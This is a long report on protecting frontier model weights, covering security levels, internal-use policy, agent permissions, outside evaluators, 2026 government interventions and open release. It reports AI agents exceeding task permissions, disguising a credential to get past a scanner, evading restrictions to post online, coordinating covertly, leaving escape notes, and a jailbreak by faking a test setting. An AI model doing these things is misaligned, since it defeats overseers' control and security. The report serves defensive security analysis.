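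The Google and OpenAI prosecutions mentioned earlier do not fit these controls well because they concerned documents and an allegedly hidden recording device rather than weights. An older case on RAND's list followed a similar pattern, though it did not involve AI. Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, was sentenced in 2012 to four years in prison for stealing trade secrets before boarding a plane to China.

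A cap on outbound data would not have stopped any of the three, since documents are small and a recording of a meeting doesn't pass through the servers that hold weights. RAND explains in a later report that knowledge of the techniques behind AI models is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

These cases are weak evidence about how often insiders try to take weights. Weights may be harder to steal than documents, or less useful to a buyer, or companies may have failed to notice the thefts. The cases show that criminal law usually deals with insiders after they have taken secrets out of the company, which is too late for weights.

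### RAND's 2026 framework for SL3

RAND's 2024 benchmarks were a starting point for security teams. When RAND announced that study, it said companies should not treat the benchmarks as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, goes further by proposing a standardized framework for SL3, the first level that covers insiders. The framework contains 262 security controls against organized cybercrime and insider threats, designed so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

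RAND adapted the controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a general catalog of security and privacy controls. The catalog predates frontier AI and leaves many details for each organization to fill in. For example, its control on dual authorization requires two people to approve certain actions, which the organization chooses. For model weights, these could include copying a checkpoint or changing the list of approved users. Another control requires an organization to block every program it hasn't approved, but the organization decides which programs to approve.

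Many security teams and auditors already know the catalog, so a developer doesn't have to start with an unfamiliar list. Thiergart and colleagues chose it for SL5 for much the same reason. A company that builds SL3 from the catalog should find the stricter SL5 draft easier to compare with what it already has, though the two documents come from different organizations.

If the company fills in the blanks itself, it can require two approvals for a rare action and none for a common one, and still report that the control is in place. An outsider judging a claim of SL3 should therefore ask how the company filled in the blanks in the controls on weight access, as well as how many of the 262 controls it has adopted.

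The 262 controls respond to 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. In 2024, RAND judged that eight of its original 38 methods were realistic only for the two most capable classes of attacker, which would leave 30 for everyone else. Because 31 is close to that, RAND's view of what criminals and insiders can do has probably not changed much. The level of detail in the controls has changed more. The 2024 benchmark for SL3 added about 40 measures to those for SL1 and SL2, and many were as broad as "insider threat program".

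Six to twelve months is a short time for so many controls, since a company starting from nothing would have to introduce between 22 and 44 a month. Frontier developers already have some of them, because the lower levels consist largely of ordinary good practice. The controls that change how researchers work, such as replacing direct access with restricted tools, will probably take the longest. Introducing the controls in steps helps, because a company can first reduce the number of copies of the weights and of people with access to them, and rebuild its research software afterwards.

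By this estimate, a company that began when RAND published the framework could finish between February and August 2027. A developer that expects to have a model needing SL3 before then should already have started.

### Current claims and the two highest levels

Developers rarely state their security as a RAND level, so outsiders have to compare the protections developers describe with RAND's definitions. Anthropic's ASL-3 covers many of the same attackers as SL3, but it falls short of RAND's definition of SL3 because it leaves out insiders with access to systems that process weights. Microsoft doesn't use RAND's scale, but it says its high-risk measures protect against insiders and most cybercrime groups, which is closer to SL3's definition. Google DeepMind does refer to the scale, but it recommends a level for a future model rather than claiming to have reached it.

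It is easier to learn from public documents which controls developers use than how well those controls work. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public material and some assumptions of their own to describe a typical frontier developer, which has some combination of outbound data limits, multi-party access controls, hardware keys, separated networks and central monitoring. They also found that the public record describes the systems that enforce access rules but doesn't identify who writes the rules. That is a serious omission, because even a system that enforces its rules perfectly will admit the wrong people if the rules authorize them.

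SL4 differs from SL3 mainly in that the company no longer trusts software alone to protect the most important points. RAND assumes that a leading state may know about many software flaws that nobody else has found, so this level includes hardware limits and confidential computing. The insider program is stricter too, with occasional tests of employees' integrity. RAND also wants companies to vet their investors and to give the security team enough authority to hold its position when other departments object.

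SL5 requires a completely isolated network for weights that aren't in production use, supervision of everyone who enters, and very few outside suppliers. In the SL5 Task Force's draft, at least two authorized people must be present in the protected areas at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort. A company at SL5 also puts security before availability, so engineers can't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair an important service.

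In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was not currently possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) now proposes SL5 facilities that only run finished models, and says they could be built today from proven technology. They would use strict internal partitions and data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. RAND recommends these facilities for national security and emergency response.

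A finished model in a purpose-built facility is much easier to protect than one that hundreds of people are still training and testing. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for SL5 protection of models in development in 2028 or 2029, and wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Most of its first draft concerns work that takes years to prepare, such as building shielded facilities and persuading chip makers to change their designs. A developer that waits until its model is valuable enough to justify a top-priority state operation therefore cannot reach SL5 in time, however much it spends.

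## Internal use of a model before release

A developer could store its weights in a sealed facility that only five people may enter and still let thousands of employees use the model every day. A rule that limits access to the weights by job function doesn't stop these employees from querying the model. They can ask it to do anything it can, and they may be able to connect it to the company's own systems.

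Internal use can be heavy, and it doesn't always lead to a release. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased model called Model 2, which it had no plans to offer outside the company. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. A developer that runs a safety check only before a launch would never run it on a model like Model 2.

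Loose rules on internal use can undermine controls on weight access. An employee who can query a helpful-only version can use its dangerous abilities without stealing the weights, at least until the company closes her account. If the model is good at hacking, she might also use it to reach weights that her own account can't open. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* raises the possibility that an insider could hijack a well-behaved model and have it send its own weights to a foreign government.

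### What an internal-use policy has to settle

A company has to know which models its staff are using before it can decide who may query them. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends a full inventory. This would include helpful-only versions, models built only for internal work such as monitoring other models, and "model organisms", which researchers train to cheat or deceive in order to study the behavior. It would also include public models that staff use with fewer safeguards or more access to company systems.

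Some of these versions may never go through capability tests, because nobody plans to release them. The essay therefore proposes automatically screening every internal model for what it can do, which systems it can reach, and how much damage would follow if someone stole it or if it acted against the company. Models that pose more risk than the company's best public model would get stricter security, roughly at RAND's SL4. Most employees, such as a programmer fixing a web page, don't need a model that answers questions about nerve agents, so they could use a version with the public safeguards.

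The company also has to decide which tools each version may use. In a chat window, a model can only give an employee text, but with tools it can act on other systems directly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model stays in isolated environments. In internal deployment, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI regards the move to internal deployment as a major change in risk. Before making it, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

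A developer could divide internal deployment further by granting each tool separately. Combinations of tools need particular care, because a model that can both read confidential code and browse the internet could leak the code. The model would be fairly safe if it could browse the internet but not see the code, or if it could read the code but not send anything out.

Monitoring has to be fast as well as thorough. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal use that involves tools, currently focusing on attempts to send data out of the company. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how quickly agents act. An incident at OpenAI on September 20 suggests that human response can cause more delay than automated detection. A configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person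 began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system would have saved little time in September if staff spent most of those hours deciding what to do. OpenAI has since automated part of the decision, so work pauses if monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet.

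Finally, the policy has to specify who may switch safeguards off. OpenAI uses the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons for its staff as for the public, but testers sometimes have to work without them. Like weight access, an exemption needs independent approval and an expiry date, and it should cover only one model version and one test. The company should also add a protection for each one it removes, for example by isolating a helpful-only model more strictly than a normal one.

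For one of its internal models, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who may then continue if she thinks the alarm was false. The user probably understands the task better than anyone else, but she also wants it finished, so a second person should decide whether to restart the model after a serious alarm. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public documents name someone who can expand a deployment but don't say who can reduce or pause one. Companies may have settled this privately, but employees need to know whom to call if they see a problem at night.

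### AI agents as holders of access

The job-function rule assumes that whoever requests access is a person with a job they can lose, which is not true of an AI agent. An agent may hold credentials (passwords or digital keys that open other systems), run on machines that store weights, and take instructions from many people with different permissions.

Suppose a product manager is allowed to query one version of an unreleased model. She asks an agent that maintains training jobs to compare the last three checkpoints and put the results in a shared folder. The agent can read every checkpoint, so it might copy the checkpoint files into the folder. She would then have, perhaps unintentionally, weights that the company would never have given her. Security engineers call it a confused deputy problem when a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

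To prevent this, a company can limit each task to the permissions that three lists have in common:

permissions for the task = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

An agent acting for a user can do only what both the agent and the user are permitted to do. If a product manager is not allowed to read checkpoints, the agent cannot read them for her, although it could for an engineer with permission.

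OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that noticed a missing resource and, without a good reason, began exploring other machines. It got into machines belonging to the employee it was working for but failed to get into her colleagues' machines. The problem was contained because the agent could reach only what the employee could, but its permissions still went well beyond what the task required. OpenAI judged the incident to be low severity.

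An agent may look for ways to use any credentials it finds. In another case OpenAI describes, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, and the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. Keeping credentials out of an agent's reach is safer. A separate program can hold them, check each request and carry out only the permitted ones.

An agent's commands can run on a different machine from the one that holds its weights, as in Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard. Access should also end at a fixed time rather than when the task ends, because an agent that can work for weeks might otherwise keep its access for too long.

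Counting the people with access doesn't work well for agents either. OpenAI has used 10,000 of them on a single mathematical problem. If each made one request a day that took a person 30 seconds to approve, the approvals would take:

10,000 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours a day

Reviewing agents' requests for approval is full-time work for about ten people, who would soon stop reading the requests. A developer should therefore design an agent's environment so that ordinary work needs no approval and exceptions are rare.

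Two agents should not count as two people under multi-party authorization. Copies of the same model have the same weights and probably the same faults, so if one approves something it shouldn't, the other is likely to as well. The agents may also find ways to communicate. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be separate but used an internal software service as a message board.

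Agents that write code can also change the access rules. Carlucci and colleagues assume that a typical developer has a person review an agent's code before it is used. They point out that these reviewers check one change at a time, so permissions can loosen gradually through changes that each seem harmless. A human should approve any change to access rules or monitoring, and the company should regularly compare the full set of permissions with the one it intended.

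### Incidents and pauses in 2026

On July 20, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. A limited group had been using the model when it began to behave in ways that earlier tests had missed. In one case, it got around restrictions on outside access and published its results online, although it had been told to post them only to Slack. OpenAI paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions. It restored limited access several weeks before the disclosure and said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since. Transformer notes that the public learned of the online posting at least ten weeks after it happened.

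The day after that disclosure, OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, which had begun during an internal test of hacking ability. The agents were mainly copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI*, the agents obtained Hugging Face credentials and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The models lacked their usual safeguards, and OpenAI had not turned on its monitors for misaligned behavior in that test. Afterwards, the company cut frontier training off from the internet and extended its monitoring. When OpenAI replayed the incident with the new monitors, they raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face in the original incident. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of that result.

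In August, OpenAI paused Astra jobs that did not meet its new security requirements, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. On August 18, it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. After the September incident, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

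None of these accounts reports a theft of weights. That is reassuring for the long-horizon model, whose known failures were small, and theft was never at issue in the August pause. The Hugging Face incident leaves more doubt, because OpenAI's assurance, as relayed by Diario TI, was that customer data was unaffected, which does not cover weights. An agent with administrator access to a research cluster might well be able to reach checkpoints.

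OpenAI has disclosed more than most developers, so its prominence here doesn't prove that its controls are worse. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that Anthropic and Meta also reported models escaping their isolated environments in internal tests. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the allegation is true, the incidents above are a small sample.

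### How widely staff should use an unreleased model

Some people at the leading companies now think the best models should stay internal for good. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report published on November 24 and based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the newest internal models. They disagree about whether to reserve future models for internal use or stop training them, and some fear that executives will put profit first.

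Anthropic, which had delayed one model's pre-training to strengthen security, told Mills on the record that its responsibility covers internal use as well as releases. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had argued that it needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Mills' other sources are mostly unnamed, so her account of the mood inside the companies is hard to check. Neither company has announced a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that OpenAI released two new models a week before the Axios report.

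OpenAI's experience with the long-horizon model supports using models internally to test them, because staff found failures that the company's formal tests had missed. How many employees should take part is a separate question, and the number affects how soon they find rare failures. If a serious failure happens on average once in 10,000 sessions, the company needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At ten sessions per employee per day, 50 employees would need 60 working days and 3,000 would need one.

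If a company takes five working days to understand a failure and pause the model, 50 employees might run 2,500 sessions in that time, while 3,000 employees would run 150,000. At a rate of one failure per 10,000 sessions, the small group would cause 0.25 failures on average and the large group would cause 15. This is a reason to start testing with a small group and add people as failures become rarer and the company gets faster at stopping them.

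A model that is good at hacking can help its developer find and fix security weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its isolated environments. This is a strong argument for giving the security team early access, but the work doesn't require anyone else to have access.

The best argument for broad use is that it speeds up research. Anthropic has said that Claude writes more than 80 percent of its code. An OpenAI employee quoted by Transformer welcomed the withdrawal of the long-horizon model as a good sign for safety, while acknowledging that it came "at expense to internal acceleration". But a company that restricts its newest model can still use the previous one, so it loses only the difference between them. In August, Anthropic described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller one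 than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Restricting such a model would slow research moderately. The slowdown would be greater after a larger jump in ability, when the risk is also likely to be higher.

Broad use for research also carries a risk that testing may miss. A model that writes experimental code could hide inconvenient results or steer researchers toward false leads. Transformer points out that such small acts are very hard to catch in research, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. If the model is helping to build its successor, the damage could carry over to that model. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints.

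These arguments favor giving many employees a version of the model with safeguards on and few tools, while only small groups get helpful-only versions or agents with wide access to company systems. The developer can then widen access in steps. When a model is going to be released, someone must decide by the launch date whether its safeguards are good enough. A model like Model 2 has no launch date, so the developer should set a date for reviewing who uses it and what it can reach.

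## Access for outside testers, partners and governments

People outside the developer also use a model before its general release. Independent evaluators test it, government institutes look for national security risks, selected customers try it in their work, and cloud companies often own the machines it runs on. A developer can vet its own staff and monitor what they do on its network. It has less control over outsiders, who use their own computers and answer to another employer or to a state.

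### Four groups of outsiders

Independent evaluators check a developer's claims and look for problems its own teams have missed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists several, including METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. Apollo Research tests whether models secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and Irregular specializes in cybersecurity.

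Evaluators usually start with query access to the model, or to a helpful-only version if they are measuring dangerous abilities. Studying whether a model is deceptive may also require access to its unedited reasoning or internal activations. After their accounts expire, evaluators may still have transcripts of dangerous answers, and they still know which attacks worked.

Government institutes run similar tests, with more emphasis on national security. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under voluntary agreements. To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers can usually just query it, without access to its weights. An agreement can set an end date for access, but a developer can't easily check what a government has kept.

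Selected customers get query access because they want to use the model rather than study it. Some receive a version with fewer restrictions. For example, OpenAI offers advanced cybersecurity models to chosen defenders through its Daybreak program. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting inputs and outputs.

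A developer can close a customer's account at once, but the customer keeps the outputs and could use them for distillation, which can take as few as 1,000 examples. At 5,000 tokens each, those examples would total 5 million tokens, or one sixty-thousandth of NATO's monthly use. A cap on volume therefore can't stop a large customer from distilling a model, so the developer has to rely on contracts and on spotting suspicious patterns of queries.

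Cloud companies are a different case because the weights are on their machines. Their technicians don't need to read the weights to keep the machines running, but an administrator of an ordinary server could. Critics and Anthropic staff disagree about whether these administrators count as insiders under Anthropic's policy. A cloud company's access ends only when the developer has removed every copy, including backups. If the developer encrypts the stored copies and keeps the keys itself, it can make any forgotten copy useless by withdrawing the keys.

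### The RUSI matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, with support from Google. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, some of them from frontier developers. They covered only closed models and private evaluators, not governments, and used three levels of access that other researchers had proposed:

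- At AL1, or "black-box" access, the evaluator sends inputs, sees outputs and gets basic documentation.
- At AL2, or "grey-box" access, the evaluator sees part of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next token, or can fine-tune it on chosen data.
- At AL3, or "white-box" access, the evaluator can see everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's internal test results.

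The Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much more difficult without it. "Medium" means the access makes the harm noticeably easier, and "low" means it contributes only a little or indirectly. The ratings don't measure how bad the result would be, so query access for jailbreaks and read access for theft are both rated high, although theft is much harder to undo.

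The table shows three of the matrix's rows as columns. "Capability reconstruction" means learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one, and "manipulation" means altering the model, for example by adding a backdoor.

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
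| Manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak or other safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponization | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts its purpose | Medium | Not applicable | High |

Another row covers the machines that run the model. It is also a useful guide to cloud companies, though Hurel and colleagues had evaluators in mind. They give high ratings to stolen credentials and to access that outlasts its purpose, because access to infrastructure is the hardest kind to detect and revoke. They rate theft only medium, which seems low for a cloud administrator who can read the weights in a server's memory.

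These ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and their examples don't always involve outside testing. Their example of access that outlasts its purpose is an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of guidance open to anyone, which was a configuration mistake rather than an old account that someone forgot to close.

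### Applying the matrix to two evaluators

The matrix rates risks by the kind of access an evaluator has, without considering which version of the model the evaluator is using. For a biologist at an outside firm who spends three weeks asking an unreleased model about growing viruses, it ranks jailbreaks as the top risk. But if she is testing a helpful-only version, which has no refusals to get around, the bigger danger is that someone else uses her account or reads her transcripts. The matrix rates accidental exposure as low for query access, which is too low for transcripts that may contain working instructions.

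The controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend would still cover most of her case. The developer would give her a hardware key, limit her account to what the test needs, set it to expire automatically and review her queries for unusual patterns. Her firm would follow agreed rules on storing and deleting transcripts. The contract would forbid collecting outputs for distillation and could require her to report any dangerous ability she finds in the model within a fixed number of hours.

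The second evaluator wants to know how easily someone could retrain the model to help with cyberattacks, so she has to fine-tune it. Changing a model has four high ratings in the matrix, more than any other kind of access, but that category includes both sending examples to a fine-tuning service and editing the weights directly. With a service, the developer can run the job in an isolated environment and let her query the result. Afterward, the developer must delete the altered model as well as close her account, or a version with weakened safeguards will stay on its servers.

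If she needs to inspect the model's internals instead, the main risks are theft and accidental exposure. The matrix again gives the same rating to very different arrangements. Readings from a few layers are far less useful to a thief than the weight files, which someone with access could copy within hours. Anyone who needs to open the files should work in an environment that the developer controls, with exports blocked and every session logged.

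The matrix marks the risk of access outlasting its purpose as not applicable to reading a model's internals. This is hard to justify, because an evaluator who can still open the weight files a month after the test can copy them.

An expiry date on access doesn't help once an outsider has a copy of the weights, as the LLaMA leak of February 2023 shows. Meta had distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

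### When a partner runs the test

Responsibility is harder to assign when the evaluator also runs the test environment. The issue came up in an August 2026 testing incident involving Meta and its partner Irregular. In such arrangements, the developer generally chooses the model version and decides which safeguards to switch off, while the partner builds the simulated network and supervises the test. Either could make a serious mistake. The partner might leave an internet connection open, or the developer might supply a model without its usual monitoring and never ask how the partner isolates it.

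Hurel and colleagues assign all technical controls, such as secure environments and expiring credentials, to the developer. They treat nearly all procedural and contractual controls as joint duties and assign none to the evaluator alone. This division works well when the test runs on the developer's own servers. But a developer can't configure its partner's firewall, so when a partner hosts the test, the contract should make the partner responsible for isolating the model.

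The contract should also specify who monitors the test, who can stop it, and who will warn an outside company if the model reaches its systems. The developer remains partly responsible for a partner's mistakes because it chose to supply the model and could have inspected the environment first. Hurel and colleagues recommend requiring an assessment of an evaluator's security before it gets any access.

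### The US government's interventions in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a voluntary government review of models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

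The order puts this review before even selected customers get the model, although some press reports described it as a review before public release. The order requires protections against leaks and insiders on the government's side. It doesn't specify whether officials may only query a model or also inspect its weights. It states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the same month, quotes the same phrase from the government's letter. To be sure of complying,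 Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak of Fable 5 that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private firms had joined Anthropic's own teams in testing the safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total, but a dispute over the same safeguards still arose days after the launch.

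For foreign staff, the directive took priority over any rule based on job function. "All access" would naturally include the weights, so a foreign engineer who maintained the software that loads checkpoints would have lost access to both models even if her job required it. Anthropic didn't explain in its statement how it reorganized such work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in a note to clients titled *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls to check the nationality of AI users.

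On June 26, OpenAI announced that only a small group of government-approved partners would get its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The White House had requested the limit, and OpenAI agreed but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. In a memo first reported by The Information, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). Also on June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

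The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30 (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026), after the company added more safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations, though Anthropic was working with the government to expand that group (ICTbusiness, *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*).

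### The rules that apply now

The June directive has been lifted, so its ban on foreign nationals no longer applies to Anthropic's staff or customers. Government review before release is still voluntary. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described it as voluntary testing run by the NSA.

The administration finalized a detailed framework for these reviews in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes open models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 reports that the framework has no process for companies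 to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before its release. The companies involved were largely relying on memory for what the framework contained.

This secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the government follows the principles that developers apply to everyone else. RUSI asks whether a review needs at least 30 days or whether that was just the period the parties could agree on, and whether officials' access is limited to the capability they are testing. It contrasts the US order with the EU's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published powers to request information, evaluate models and appoint independent experts. The tests themselves can reasonably be kept secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do well on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules on who in government gets access and when it ends.

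Six companies, including Meta, also signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, internal teams that check those controls, outside auditors, and a committee of independent board members. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These accounts describe controls on how models behave, not on who may hold their weights.

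Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company for months could follow a model through training and internal use, which someone who receives a finished model for three weeks can't do. An auditor under the accord might do much less, since an audit can consist mainly of checking records.

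The pledges alone don't show what access the evaluators have since received. To judge that, an outsider would need to know which systems the evaluators can open, whether they can query helpful-only versions, and whether the company can remove the evaluators after an unwelcome finding.

### Better scrutiny and more to secure

Each outsider who can reach the weights adds to the risk. If each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance of misusing it in a year, as assumed earlier, adding three outside teams of ten people to 25 employees raises the chance of at least one person doing so from about 2.5 to about 5.4 percent. The evaluators' laptops, offices and stored transcripts are a further risk because they may be less secure than the developer's own.

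Keeping outsiders away also creates risks, because a developer that is the only tester of its own models, and is under commercial pressure, is likely to miss some of their faults. Evaluators who see only a model's outputs can try a limited number of inputs and may misunderstand why it behaves as it does. Hurel and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers restrict access because of security concerns and evaluators then lack the information they need. They also note that some companies give outsiders almost no access to non-public models. Companies can use security as an excuse for this, because outsiders can rarely check whether the concern is genuine.

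The conflict comes mostly from direct access to the weights. If the 30 outside researchers query the model, or run their analyses on the developer's machines with limits on what they can take out, the number of people who can copy the weights stays at 25. Developers can therefore grant query access fairly freely, including to helpful-only versions, as long as they protect the accounts and transcripts. They should reserve direct access to the weights for the few studies that can't work without it, and run those studies in a secure facility.

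An evaluator who works through the developer's interface has to trust that the right model is behind it. The developer could supply a safer version than the one it plans to launch, or change the model after the test. Recording a digital fingerprint of the tested checkpoint would partly address this problem. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weights, and it will almost certainly change if any weight changes. An auditor with deeper access could then check whether the developer launched the same weights that the evaluator tested.

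## How publishing weights compares with restricting them

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the access it would otherwise allow only a few employees and evaluators. Researchers can then study the model without asking permission, and other people can retrain it to ignore its safeguards. The developer can't undo publication, but before publishing it can protect the weights just as strictly as a company that plans to keep its weights private.

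### One model under both policies

Suppose a developer trains a model before deciding whether to publish it. The table shows what the developer can control at each stage under either choice.

| Stage | If the weights stay private | If the developer publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Who can copy, change, run or query each checkpoint | The same |
| Testing | Which staff and outsiders test the model, and with what access | The same |
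| Release | Who has an account, which filters run and how much each customer uses | Which version to publish, when, and under what license |
| Discovery of a flaw | Can repair the hosted model for every user at once | Can publish a repaired version, but people can keep the old one |
| Withdrawal | Can close the service and delete the weights | Can stop offering the download |

Access during testing can be the same whether a developer plans to publish the weights or host the model, but the tests should differ. A developer that will host the model can test it together with its filters and monitoring. Before an open release, the developer has to assume that someone will remove the model's refusals, so its testers should try to remove them and then measure how dangerous the modified model is.

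After a developer publishes a model's weights, its control over their use is mostly legal. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that Meta cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless users share them. Meta's terms forbid using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, for example, but Meta would probably learn of a breach only if somebody reported it.

Researchers at the security firm Mindgard recently spent a week getting past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They interfered with its standing instructions and got it to act as if it were running in a safe test environment. According to CBS News, the model then produced dangerous information about bioweapons, cyberattacks and assassinations. Mindgard told Moonshot but had not received a reply. Even a quick reply would have had limited effect, because Moonshot couldn't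 change the copies that people already had.

Withdrawing published weights does not stop people from using copies they already have. Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B through its download page and recommends a newer model instead, as an ordinary replacement rather than a safety measure, but existing copies still work. By contrast, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for every customer in June 2026 after an order from the US government, and Meta could not have complied with a similar order for Llama.

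A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but it can't undo publication.

### Reasons to guard weights before publishing them

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 openly and signed the White House commitment to restrict unreleased weights. A developer has several reasons, some stronger than others, to keep an engineer from accessing weights before release, even when she will be able to download them at home a month later.

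Anthony Barrett argued that developers need time to find out what a model can do. He wanted them to begin with restricted access and publish the weights only after enough time had passed without substantial harm. His comment is quoted in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a US telecommunications agency.

Mistral AI, a French company, did something similar with Mistral Large 4. It offered the model through its API as a preview on October 6, 2026, promised the weights by the end of the month and published them on October 29, according to *Mistral Large 4*, a German-language article on news.at. During those 23 days, Mistral could have watched how customers used the model and changed or withheld the weights, but withholding them would have been embarrassing after that promise. A preview is better evidence of caution if the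 developer announces beforehand which findings would stop the release.

Testing is useful mainly because the developer can still decide not to publish. Suppose two more months of tests have a 5 percent chance of revealing a danger that would make the developer cancel the release. Let *H* be the net harm of publishing the dangerous model, and *B* the benefit of having a safe one two months earlier. Waiting is better if:

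0.05 × *H* > 0.95 × *B*, or *H* > 19 × *B*

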